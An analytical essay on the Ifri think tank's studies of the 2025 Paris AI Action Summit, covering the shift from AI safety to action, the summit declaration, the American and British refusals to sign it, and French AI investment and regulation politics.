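# Ifri on the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and French AI diplomacy

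## Ifri and the move from AI safety to AI action

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to deal with the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The first two concentrated on AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The French hosts put adoption, investment and access first. Researchers at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a Paris think tank, analysed this shift.

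Thierry de Montbrial founded Ifri in 1979. It is a private non-profit foundation, which the French state recognised as being of public utility by decree in November 2022. No ministry supervises it, and its studies carry a notice that the opinions are the author's alone. Ifri says on the page of its *Center for Geopolitics of Technology* that it relies largely on private donors, companies and individuals, and counts over 90 partner companies and organisations in 2026. It launched the centre in 2020 to give a European view of critical technologies. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a political scientist who had worked on military AI and arms control, has directed the centre since February 2024 and wrote its main study for the summit, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (2025).

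Benjamin Pajot, who wrote *Les risques de l'IA* (2024) as an associate researcher at the centre, had earlier handled digital and cyber questions for the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff (CAPS). Julien Nocetti was the CAPS adviser on those questions in February 2025. Five days before the summit, he told a parliamentary committee that AI was primarily a matter of competing narratives between techno-optimists and alarmists. He said he was speaking for himself. Parts of his testimony, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), closely resemble Pajot's study and list the same four strategic resources in the same order (data, semiconductors, computing power, talent).

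Ideas, and at least one person, have moved between the ministry's planners and Ifri. This is ordinary for a foreign policy institute and does not show that the ministry steers what Ifri publishes. De Roucy-Rochegonde also had access, and cites her own interview with an adviser to the president. Any deference would probably show in the treatment of French interests, since a Paris institute risks little by criticizing American companies. She is fairly blunt about those interests. In the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, France claimed to be defending innovation but in her view really wanted to help the French company Mistral AI grow. The influence of corporate money is harder to judge, because the number of partners does not show how much each one pays.

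### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 was small, capped at 100 people from 30 countries according to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. According to Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025), the signatories called for cooperation on the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones of the day), criminal misuse of publicly available models and possible existential risks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that the United States soon copied. The summit also started work on a shared scientific account of the risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated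 the report and published it a week before the Paris meeting.

The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, pledged to work on reducing the risks of their models and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit. Governments committed to defining risk thresholds for the most advanced models. CSIS counted only 11 signatories to the political declaration, most of them Western.

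The next gathering, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, was for officials rather than leaders. It was the first session of the international network formed by the safety institutes. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. De Roucy-Rochegonde thought the institutes might in time become a source of international standards, built up from concrete technical questions. France did not yet have its own institute, and announced one, INESIA, on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit.

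The Paris summit was far bigger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and a week of scientific, cultural and business events around the two days at the Grand Palais. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French presidency divided the work into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Each theme had an envoy and a working group, and the groups had more than 700 participants in all. India sat on the steering committee and in all five groups, and co-chaired the one on governance. Safety, which had filled the whole agenda at Bletchley Park, was now part of the "trust in AI" theme.

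### Why France changed the theme

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, called for "concrete action" in July 2024, according to the headline of Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). The American election was still more than three months away, so the emphasis on action did not begin as a concession to Donald Trump. Bouverot later explained this emphasis in a podcast interview that Neuillé quotes, saying that talk of safety tends to dwell on risks and holds people back, and that after two summits "you're not just meeting to meet".

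The organisers also argued for including more countries in AI governance. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they pointed out that seven countries take part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 take part in none, and that a summit for a few technically advanced states could not correct this. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: wide access to safe and independent AI, AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive governance. Bouverot was franker before the Assemblée nationale, where she described a clear economic aim of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. Macron made a similar point in his speech at the end of the first day, calling the summit an expression of France's belief in progress, according to Vie publique's record.

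De Roucy-Rochegonde describes all this as "summit diplomacy", in which states try to become leaders in AI governance by hosting large international conferences. Sunak wanted the Bletchley Park summit to be his political legacy. In her account, France had to stand out from its predecessors, so it took a "resolutely positive and optimistic approach" to present itself as one of the world capitals of AI. Rwanda had also announced a summit. She sees a drawback in this practice, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's complaint of July 2024 that governments had come to treat AI as "a vehicle for economic nationalism". Pajot had made a similar point in June 2024, writing that summits give states a chance at nation branding as well as meeting a real need for governance.

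The evidence for this reading is good, mainly because the French government was fairly open about the motive. The foreign ministry announced that Paris would become "the artificial intelligence (AI) capital of the world" for the occasion, and the press kit has four pages on French strengths, from start-ups to nuclear electricity, before the summit's aims. It is harder to tell how much image-making mattered compared with the wish to include more countries, because a large, cheerful summit with a hundred delegations serves both. GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) adds a third explanation, that European leaders were having second thoughts about their early AI laws because of the effect on competitiveness.

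Pajot had also written that the French summit should open up to civil society, widen its themes and balance safety with support for entrepreneurs. That is close to the programme France adopted. It is unclear from the study whether he was giving advice or passing on what officials already had in mind.

### Who warns of what

The broader subject of *Les risques de l'IA* is how people talk about AI risk and what they stand to gain from doing so. Pajot takes an interpretive approach, retracing the main public debates and looking for the interests behind each position. He does not define a body of texts, report interviews or give a rule for choosing his examples, and most of his 173 notes cite press articles, many from *Le Monde*, *Politico* and *The Washington Post*. This approach can map positions and suggest motives for them, but it cannot establish how common those motives are.

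Pajot finds two loud camps, both from Silicon Valley. The enthusiasts expect AI to solve almost everything, while the pessimists fear that it could end humanity. Both assume that artificial general intelligence, a system able to match humans across cognitive tasks, is on its way, and some people belong to both camps. Warnings of extinction come from effective altruists (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, part of which gives great weight to the far future) and from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, with money from technology fortunes. Warnings that China will overtake the West come from American hawks and from companies that want to avoid regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI stress the dangers of open-source models, which others can download and adapt, while Meta and IBM, which gain from an open market, campaign for them. Pajot argues that the environmental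 impact of AI and the widening gap between rich and poor countries deserve far more attention.

He argues that long-term warnings serve large companies in several ways. A debate about extinction takes up regulators' limited attention, leaving less for tax, copyright or the social effects of products already on sale. The remedies that suit an extreme danger, such as licences, prior declarations and restrictions on open-source models, also raise the cost of entering the market, which established companies can bear more easily than newcomers. A moratorium can slow down a rival. And an executive who calls for regulation in general terms passes responsibility to the regulator, while the company's lobbyists work on the text. His best evidence, which concerns this last point, is *Time*'s reporting that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to water down the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman,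 was publicly asking for rules.

Pajot does not address a problem with this theory. A company that wants weaker rules and a company that wants licences to keep out competitors want opposite things. If a call for strict rules counts as building barriers, a call for light rules as seeking freedom, and a defence of open models as protecting market share, then any position a company takes confirms the theory. Each charge may be true of some company. But the theory gives no way to tell which warnings are insincere, and even a self-interested warning can be correct.

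The Paris summit offers a rough test of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's nearer problems. Leaders there said little about extinction, so the nearer problems should have received more attention. Yet CSIS's Caroli found few concrete measures in the final declaration. It included a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories on jobs, but no substantial commitments on the environment. This suggests that talk of distant dangers was not the main obstacle, though one summit, held with a new American administration hostile to regulation, does not settle the matter. De Roucy-Rochegonde, who repeats the charge of distraction, concedes in the same passage that the calls for oversight came directly from attention to such dangers.

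Pajot's discussion of biological weapons is now the most dated part of his analysis. He granted that the worry was legitimate, but warned readers against the "sirens" of effective altruism and noted that early studies had found no qualitative leap in what language models could offer an attacker. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). The evidence on real-world effect is still mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices, found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants could complete a core set of laboratory tasks.

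### The letter of May 2023

De Roucy-Rochegonde takes Pajot's suspicion much further. She writes that when Elon Musk, Altman and others like them claimed to fear catastrophe in a May 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on generative AI, their aim was "only to hold their competitors back" while they made up for their own technological shortcomings.

No such letter appeared in May 2023. She seems to have merged two documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Altman did not. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic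 signed this statement, which did not ask for a pause. Her own footnote on extinction warnings, about thirty pages earlier in the study, cites a *New York Times* report of 30 May.

The mistake matters because the motive depends on who signed which text. It fits only Musk. He helped to fund the Future of Life Institute and, as Pajot points out, ran companies that competed with the leaders in AI, which is circumstantial evidence for the motive. OpenAI was ahead in the spring of 2023, so Altman had no technological lag to make up, and the statement he signed would not have slowed anyone down. Many signatories had no AI company to protect. Stuart Russell, whom de Roucy-Rochegonde quotes with approval on economic nationalism, was a prominent signatory of the March letter. Geoffrey Hinton, whose resignation from Google she describes as a serious warning, signed the May statement.

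She gives no source for the motive. The sentences just before it draw on Pajot, who was more careful. He wrote that one could question the sincerity of such positions and that they *may* aim to slow competitors. Eight months later, she turned this possibility, supported by one good example, into a flat statement about a whole group.

The Future of Life Institute's later conduct also counts against a purely commercial reading. In recommendations to Macron four days before the Paris summit, it thanked him for emphasizing action and asked that the meeting build on the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits (Future of Life Institute, 2025). When it saw the declaration, it urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. By then the large American companies were courting a president who opposed regulation, and a lobby working for them would have been unlikely to keep asking for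 more of it.

### What Paris left out

The sharpest criticism of the new theme came from people who thought the long-term risks were real. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, writing in their own names, called the summit a setback for global AI risk management. They objected to its tone, including the banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They also complained that the organisers had sidelined the hundred scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and had scheduled no follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul.

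CSIS's account supports the second complaint. Many of the companies had kept their promise, but none presented its framework in Paris. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". On Pajot's theory, his criticism could be discounted as company self-interest, but the follow-up was missing whatever his motives were. Its absence also counts against the organisers by their own standard, because they had written in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that the summit would take stock of the companies' voluntary safety commitments.

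Caroli goes too far, though, when she writes that the concept of safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents. The organisers wrote in the press kit that safety and security were "central to trust". In the French text of the declaration, on the Gendarmerie nationale website, the signatories credited the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits with a decisive role in international cooperation on AI safety. The English version, on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among the priorities. The nearest thing to a French reply is that safety was still there, as one condition of trust among several. That answers the charge of silence but not the one about follow-up, which was about what companies had to show and to whom.

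France could also point to the interest a broader summit had attracted. The French Foreign Ministry reported in a memo on the results that the 44 members of the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had first proposed, had met, and that seven more states, including Cambodia, Morocco and Rwanda, were interested in joining. A commentary published on eTrade for all, a site about digital trade and development, judged the Paris summit a success because it moved past Bletchley's focus on risk. But the partnership has no binding rules, and adding members does not help verify whether AI laboratories have kept their commitments.

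Campos and Touzet took up an Oxford report's suggestion that later summits run on two tracks, rather than asking for a return to small meetings. One track would deal with the governance of frontier AI, in the Bletchley tradition. The other would include a much larger group and deal with what advanced AI could do for the public interest.

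## What Ifri asked of the summit and the declaration two allies refused

De Roucy-Rochegonde's study came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit. She argues that AI has too many rulebooks and too many places to negotiate them, and that governments need much more than a second track of summits. She calls for binding commitments, with inspections and penalties for those who break them. In her conclusion, she hopes that Paris might lead to an "AI Paris Agreement".

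### Three rulebooks and three hundred initiatives

She divides the regulatory world into three blocs. The European Union has one general law, the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring by governments. For others, such as software that screens job applicants, it sets requirements for data quality, transparency and human oversight. For chatbots, it requires little more than that users know they are dealing with a machine. Legislators added a separate category for general-purpose models in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Most unlisted uses fall outside the law, as do military ones. The Union hopes for a "Brussels effect", in which the size of its market leads foreign companies and governments to adopt its rules.

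China regulates AI one application at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then, in July 2023, generative AI services open to the public. De Roucy-Rochegonde, following the researcher Matt Sheehan, argues that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company staff work out much of this regulation through debate, rather than Xi Jinping dictating it all from the top.

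The United States relied mostly on voluntary guidance until October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to set up tests for high-risk systems. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the study appeared.

These rules conflict because each applies beyond its own borders. The European law covers any company that sells AI in the Union, the Chinese measures cover foreign providers that serve the Chinese public, and Biden's order had a clause on foreign customers of American computing services. A developer active in all three markets could face contradictory demands. Each bloc also has reason to want its own rules to prevail, partly because they may slow the other two.

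Forty-seven countries have also adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The G7 has a code of conduct for developers, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding convention. Nocetti, the foreign ministry adviser, told parliament on 5 February that there were more than 300 initiatives in total, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025).

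No foreign ministry can staff all of these, so governments choose among them. De Roucy-Rochegonde calls the result forum shopping, in which a state goes to the body whose rules suit its interests. That may mean lax rules for itself or strict ones for its competitors. This is plausible, but she does not trace a case of it over AI. China's activity at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, comes closest.

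She also repeats, without a source, the organisers' figures that seven countries take part in every initiative and 119 in none. These cannot cover all the forums she describes, because she says all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The figures make sense only as a count of initiatives outside the UN system. The exclusion is still real but narrower, since the 119 countries can vote on general principles at the UN but have no seat in the smaller groups where richer states work out the details.

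### What she wanted instead

She starts with wider membership because she thinks consensus will fail without it. Governments in the Global South can see regulation as protection from harms that often hit their people first, or as a barrier that keeps the technology out of their reach, so rules have to come with access. France was planning a foundation for this purpose, with a target of 2.5 billion euros. A footnote citing her interview with the president's adviser adds that the money would also help prevent a Chinese monopoly on building AI capacity in poorer countries.

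Her pages on technical standards are the most original in the study. A law may require an AI system to be "robust", but the engineers on standards committees decide what that means in practice, and large companies hold many of the seats. At ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, members who pay more get more votes. In 2022, Huawei employees led the Irish and Austrian delegations to the international committee on AI standards, and Microsoft employees led the British and German ones. A Huawei job description listed "countering European legislation" among the objectives. All of this comes from one interview with an unnamed standardisation expert and deserves checking. The names of the delegation heads, at least, should be easy to confirm.

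She adds two conditions. International rules need national laws behind them, or companies will move to the most permissive country. And since nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, the rules must be easy to revise. Her examples are Article 97 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission itself update parts of the law, and the Council of Europe's convention, which avoids regulating any particular technology.

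But she cares most about enforcement, and she argues for it by examining three institutions that others want to copy. One is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which is the model for a shared public computing centre. The German association LAION has proposed such a centre with some 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models. Researchers would depend less on large companies and would publish all their findings, but a laboratory has no power to inspect anyone.

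The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear energy and has inspectors who watch for diversion to weapons. That seems a good fit for a technology with civil and military uses, and Sunak, Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have all favoured something like it. De Roucy-Rochegonde objects that the agency, founded in 1957, could not monitor weapons programmes effectively until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Leaders who begin by founding an agency have the order wrong, because inspectors need obligations to check compliance with. The analogy also fails because governments control most nuclear technology, whereas a handful of companies hold and sell the strongest AI, and AI spreads far more cheaply than enriched uranium.

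The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research and lays out policy options without recommending any. She grants that a similar panel for AI would be useful, given how little companies disclose, but sees no path from it to a binding treaty. She dismisses that possibility too quickly. She writes that the IPCC organises the annual climate conferences, but these are held under the UN climate convention, a separate body. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about that convention two years later, so a scientific panel can contribute to a treaty even though it has no power to make one.

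Her title for the hoped-for agreement is also an odd choice, because under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate each country sets its own target and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish anyone. By her own study's standard, this would hardly count as real regulation. She makes a good case that enforcement is missing, but she doesn't explain what AI inspectors would examine (chips, models or company records, for example) or which penalties could sway Washington or Beijing.

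### The declaration

The French organisers convened a working group on governance, not a treaty negotiation. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired it, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it aimed to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needs.

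The declaration was also nearly finished when de Roucy-Rochegonde published her study on 3 February. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Commission sent them the final version on 4 February. The Council's note classes the text as a "non-binding instrument".

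Bouverot, the president's envoy, told the Assemblée nationale on 5 February that the declaration should reflect a consensus on the inclusive development of AI. When a deputy asked what concrete conclusion she hoped for, she replied that the summit's purpose was hard to reduce to one point, but that in each field the organisers wanted either practical action or some progress towards consensus. Nocetti, also speaking before the summit, described a more ambitious aim. He said France wanted to unblock the debate and propose a model of governance, as he thought it had done for the oceans and the internet.

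The Élysée's short *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) affirms six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". The signatories' firmest commitment is a platform and incubator for public interest AI, whose nine founding members are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI. The signatories also welcome an observatory of AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, and reaffirm a UN dialogue and scientific panel that UN members agreed to in September 2024.

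The Prime Minister of Canada's website lists 60 signatories (CSIS counted 61): 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, as did all 27 EU members, which make up nearly half of the countries.

| De Roucy-Rochegonde's remedy | What the signatories agreed | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion of the Global South | A public interest AI platform and help with building capacity | Sums and deadlines |
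| Technical standards | Policy standards in line with international frameworks | Any change in who writes them |
| Coordination with national law | Respect for each country's own framework | A duty to legislate |
| Rules that can adapt | Follow-up at later meetings | Rules |
| Order among the forums | Efforts that complement and do not duplicate each other | A body to coordinate them |
| Verification and sanctions | A mention of the voluntary commitments from Seoul | Both |

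The text comes closest to her wishes on inclusion. Seven African countries signed it, compared with three at Bletchley Park. She got nothing on enforcement, and the timetable suggests she never had much chance of it.

China's signature fits her study's prediction that Beijing might be tempted to take over the West's narrative for its own purposes as the United States withdrew from multilateral affairs. But the signature is weak confirmation, because China took on no obligations by signing.

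### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the declaration, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The best official evidence of its reasons is therefore the speech Vice President JD Vance gave to the other leaders on 11 February.

Vance opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The Daily Signal quotes him as saying that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making its growth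 good for workers. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which he said forced American companies into censorship, and its General Data Protection Regulation. He also warned, as CSIS and others noted, against authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and propaganda, which sounded like a reference to China.

CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. De Roucy-Rochegonde gave the French broadcaster RFI much the same explanation on 14 February. She told Coffey, in *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*, that the American refusal to sign was to be expected because the vocabulary of "inclusive and sustainable AI" did not fit the new administration's priorities. She also blamed "oligarchs", the heads of the big technology companies, for pushing an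 agenda hostile to regulation and to Europe.

The first part of her explanation holds up well. Under Biden, the United States had signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which has much of the same vocabulary. Its signatories endorse inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and human rights, so the wording had changed less than the US government had. The second part is harder to test, since Vance's speech shows what the administration wanted but not who persuaded it.

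The organisers had some warning about the vocabulary. At the hearing on 5 February, Michel Guiniot, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National, asked whether "inclusive" AI meant militant AI. He also noted that the summit's term "efficient" governance echoed the name of Musk's new efficiency department in Washington. Bouverot answered that the organisers had chosen the round-table titles well before the past fortnight, and not for political reasons. By then, EU governments had received the declaration as a final text, with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title.

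The French had already moved a long way towards the American position. CSIS's Caroli thought that the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's shift from rights and risks to opportunity and investment. But the United States did not sign, because Macron still wanted rules. Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", while Macron spoke of the need for "rules" and a "framework of trust", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. De Roucy-Rochegonde had written a week earlier that nobody had proved that regulation stifles innovation. That is a fair answer to Vance, although she has no data for her own suggestion that European rules appear to encourage innovation.

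### The British refusal

Downing Street gave its reasons the same day. A spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He denied any link with the American decision, saying "This isn't about the US." However, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reported speculation that London mostly wanted to side with Washington.

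Ministers repeated these two reasons for months in almost the same words. Lord Vallance gave them on 26 February in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, gave them in a letter to a fellow peer on 24 July. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, added on 7 March, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security but had failed on some parts. None of the ministers said which parts, and when the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords on 29 April which words the government had wanted to remove, Vallance offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).

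De Roucy-Rochegonde found Britain's refusal more unexpected than the American one, because the Bletchley Declaration, a British achievement, "went roughly in the same direction". She is right about values, since the signatories of both texts want human-centric and inclusive AI, cite human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and promise to help developing countries build capacity.

The two declarations differ sharply on danger. The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, discussed the loss of human control, and said the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for testing them. The Paris signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity.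 They did not mention frontier models, biotechnology or loss of control. A British government that cared about what its predecessor had put into the Bletchley declaration had reason to dislike the Paris one.

So the complaint about security is credible, and two other facts support it. Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on cybersecurity and sustainability, which suggests that it did not share the American distaste for the word "sustainable". Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, although that change would also have pleased Washington.

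The complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley signatories created no governing body either, and Britain was proud of their text. Taken at face value, though, the complaint is close to de Roucy-Rochegonde's criticism of international AI policy, since she had asked for concrete action instead of symbolic gestures. She told RFI that the refusals were "emblematic" of the difficulties of multilateralism, which describes the American position better than the British one, at least as Britain presented it.

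None of this explains why Britain refused to sign. The text was non-binding, so it could easily have signed and expressed regret about the omissions. Japan, Canada and Australia had also signed at Bletchley Park, and they accepted the Paris wording. A wish to stay close to the new US administration would explain the refusal, and Britain could also have had a sincere objection on security. Giulia Torchio of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, called the two refusals "not entirely surprising" and began her explanation with Vance (Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*). Without the disputed wording, it is impossible to say how much each motive counted.

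De Roucy-Rochegonde called the absence of both countries "a slap in the face for French diplomacy", especially since the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies behind a text centred on human rights. Their absence was embarrassing because one leads the world in AI and the other had started the series of summits. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* reported that the French hosts then tried to play down the declaration's value.

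But an alliance of democracies was hard to combine with such an open summit. China, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the declaration, as did most of the large democracies, including India, Brazil, Japan and Germany. Four other countries on the Bletchley list, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, are also missing from the Paris one, but their absence drew far less attention.

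## Macron's AI strategy of investment, Mistral and electricity

The French hosts had more success with investors than with the British and American governments. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France, more than forty times what the state's own AI plans had cost since 2018.

### Whose 109 billion

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, told a parliamentary committee on 18 March 2025 that the entire announced total was private investment in AI infrastructure, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025). This infrastructure consists of data centres and the clusters of chips inside them. The two largest pledges came from the United Arab Emirates, with 30 to 50 billion euros for a single campus, and from the Canadian asset manager Brookfield, with 20 billion. The Emirati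 pledge is only loosely private, because the French and Emirati governments announced it together. Its 20-billion-euro range also means that the total can't be very exact, although it is quoted to the nearest billion.

Macron launched the national AI strategy in 2018. Chappaz said the two state plans since then totalled 2.5 billion euros and had strengthened French research and talent. She also cited more than 1,000 AI start-ups, which had raised nearly 2 billion euros in 2024. The summit opened a new phase, with data centres as the main priority. The public sums she gave for this phase were modest. France would spend 360 million euros on nine centres of excellence, to train 100,000 people for AI jobs by 2030. Current AI, a public interest foundation, started with 400 million euros from governments and companies. De Roucy-Rochegonde had reported a target of 2.5 billion. The European Commission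 promised a larger plan of 200 billion euros across the Union, 50 billion of it public.

The pledges have kept growing. At the end of May 2026, the Japanese investor SoftBank committed to develop 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France for up to 75 billion euros, as Stanciuc reported in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026). A first phase of about 45 billion would deliver 3.1 gigawatts in the northern region of Hauts-de-France. SoftBank's commitment was the centrepiece of that year's Choose France, a government event for investors, where companies promised about 93 billion euros for 71 projects. If that total includes SoftBank's whole plan, SoftBank accounts for about four-fifths of it. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's objection that Macron does not control most of the money and infrastructure behind his pitch.

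These totals are what investors said they would spend over many years. They do not show how much of the 109 billion had been spent on working data centres by late 2026.

Macron's own target from that autumn better shows what he thought was still missing. On 15 November 2026, he called for one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, at a cost of about 50 billion euros over five years, according to Njeh's *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (2026). He wanted part of Europe's capacity reserved for European companies, and said the new gigawatt would let Mistral stay in the competition. SoftBank alone plans five times as much in France, so the separate target suggests that Macron did not expect European developers to get much of SoftBank's capacity.

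The prices per gigawatt also differ widely, at 50 billion euros for Macron and about 15 billion for SoftBank. SoftBank's figure probably covers the buildings and power supply, while its customers bring most of the chips, which are the largest cost. The customers would then decide how the computing power is used, and few companies outside the United States can fill gigawatts of data centres with chips. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs argued in June 2026 that building data centres in France will not solve the problem of sovereignty if their computing power goes mainly to American giants (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Dependance Day* (2026)).

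### Mistral and the AI Act

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, develops language models, many of them open-source. That same year, European legislators decided to impose obligations on general-purpose models as well as on particular uses of AI, and Mistral was the French company with the most to lose. France, together with Germany and Italy, resisted and proposed codes of conduct instead. De Roucy-Rochegonde, who thinks the real aim was to help Mistral, told Coffey that the company had a lot of government support and that in the negotiations "France wanted to protect this French nugget".

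There is good circumstantial evidence for this. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, had become an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, and he campaigned against the rules on models. Mistral's interests also differed from those of French start-ups in general, most of which build products on somebody else's model. If their product falls under the AI Act, they need to know how that model works and what its limits are, and the new duties oblige its developer to tell them. Fewer duties for Mistral could therefore mean more work for its customers. But Germany and Italy took the same position, which Mistral's interests do not explain very well.

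Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the opposite case in November 2023. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that he argued the regulation would favour "established businesses that can afford to meet heavy compliance requirements", with their "army of lawyers". The argument is serious even though Mensch has a commercial interest in it, and de Roucy-Rochegonde's colleague Pajot makes much the same point about licences. But whether it holds depends on how legislators write the rules. The final law reserves its heaviest duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and exempts other open models from some of the paperwork.

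Mistral was also less of an outsider than Mensch suggested. In February 2024, soon after the negotiators reached their agreement, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. De Roucy-Rochegonde lists this investment among the "predatory practices" of the big technology companies. The phrase seems too strong for a minority stake, but France had argued for lighter rules partly so that Europe would have a company independent of those companies.

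The government says it wanted to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. Chappaz told the deputies that this was the AI Act's original philosophy and France's position throughout the negotiations. She called the law a tool of competitiveness because it makes competition fair, and promised to apply it in a way that favours innovation. She is right about the original draft, since the duties on general-purpose models came later. But this doesn't refute de Roucy-Rochegonde, because France's position could have been sincere and still have benefited Mistral.

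### Does regulation hold innovation back?

De Roucy-Rochegonde's broader claim, that nobody has shown that regulation stifles innovation, was hard to dispute in February 2025 because the European law had hardly begun to apply. According to the timetable in her study, the bans on unacceptable uses took effect that month, the duties on general-purpose models would follow in August 2025, most of the rest in August 2026, and the last provisions in August 2027. Nobody could yet measure how most of the law affected European companies, so she and Mensch were both predicting its effects. She puts the burden of proof on the critics of regulation, but a start-up founder deciding where to set up a company may act on the expected cost long before anyone has proved it.

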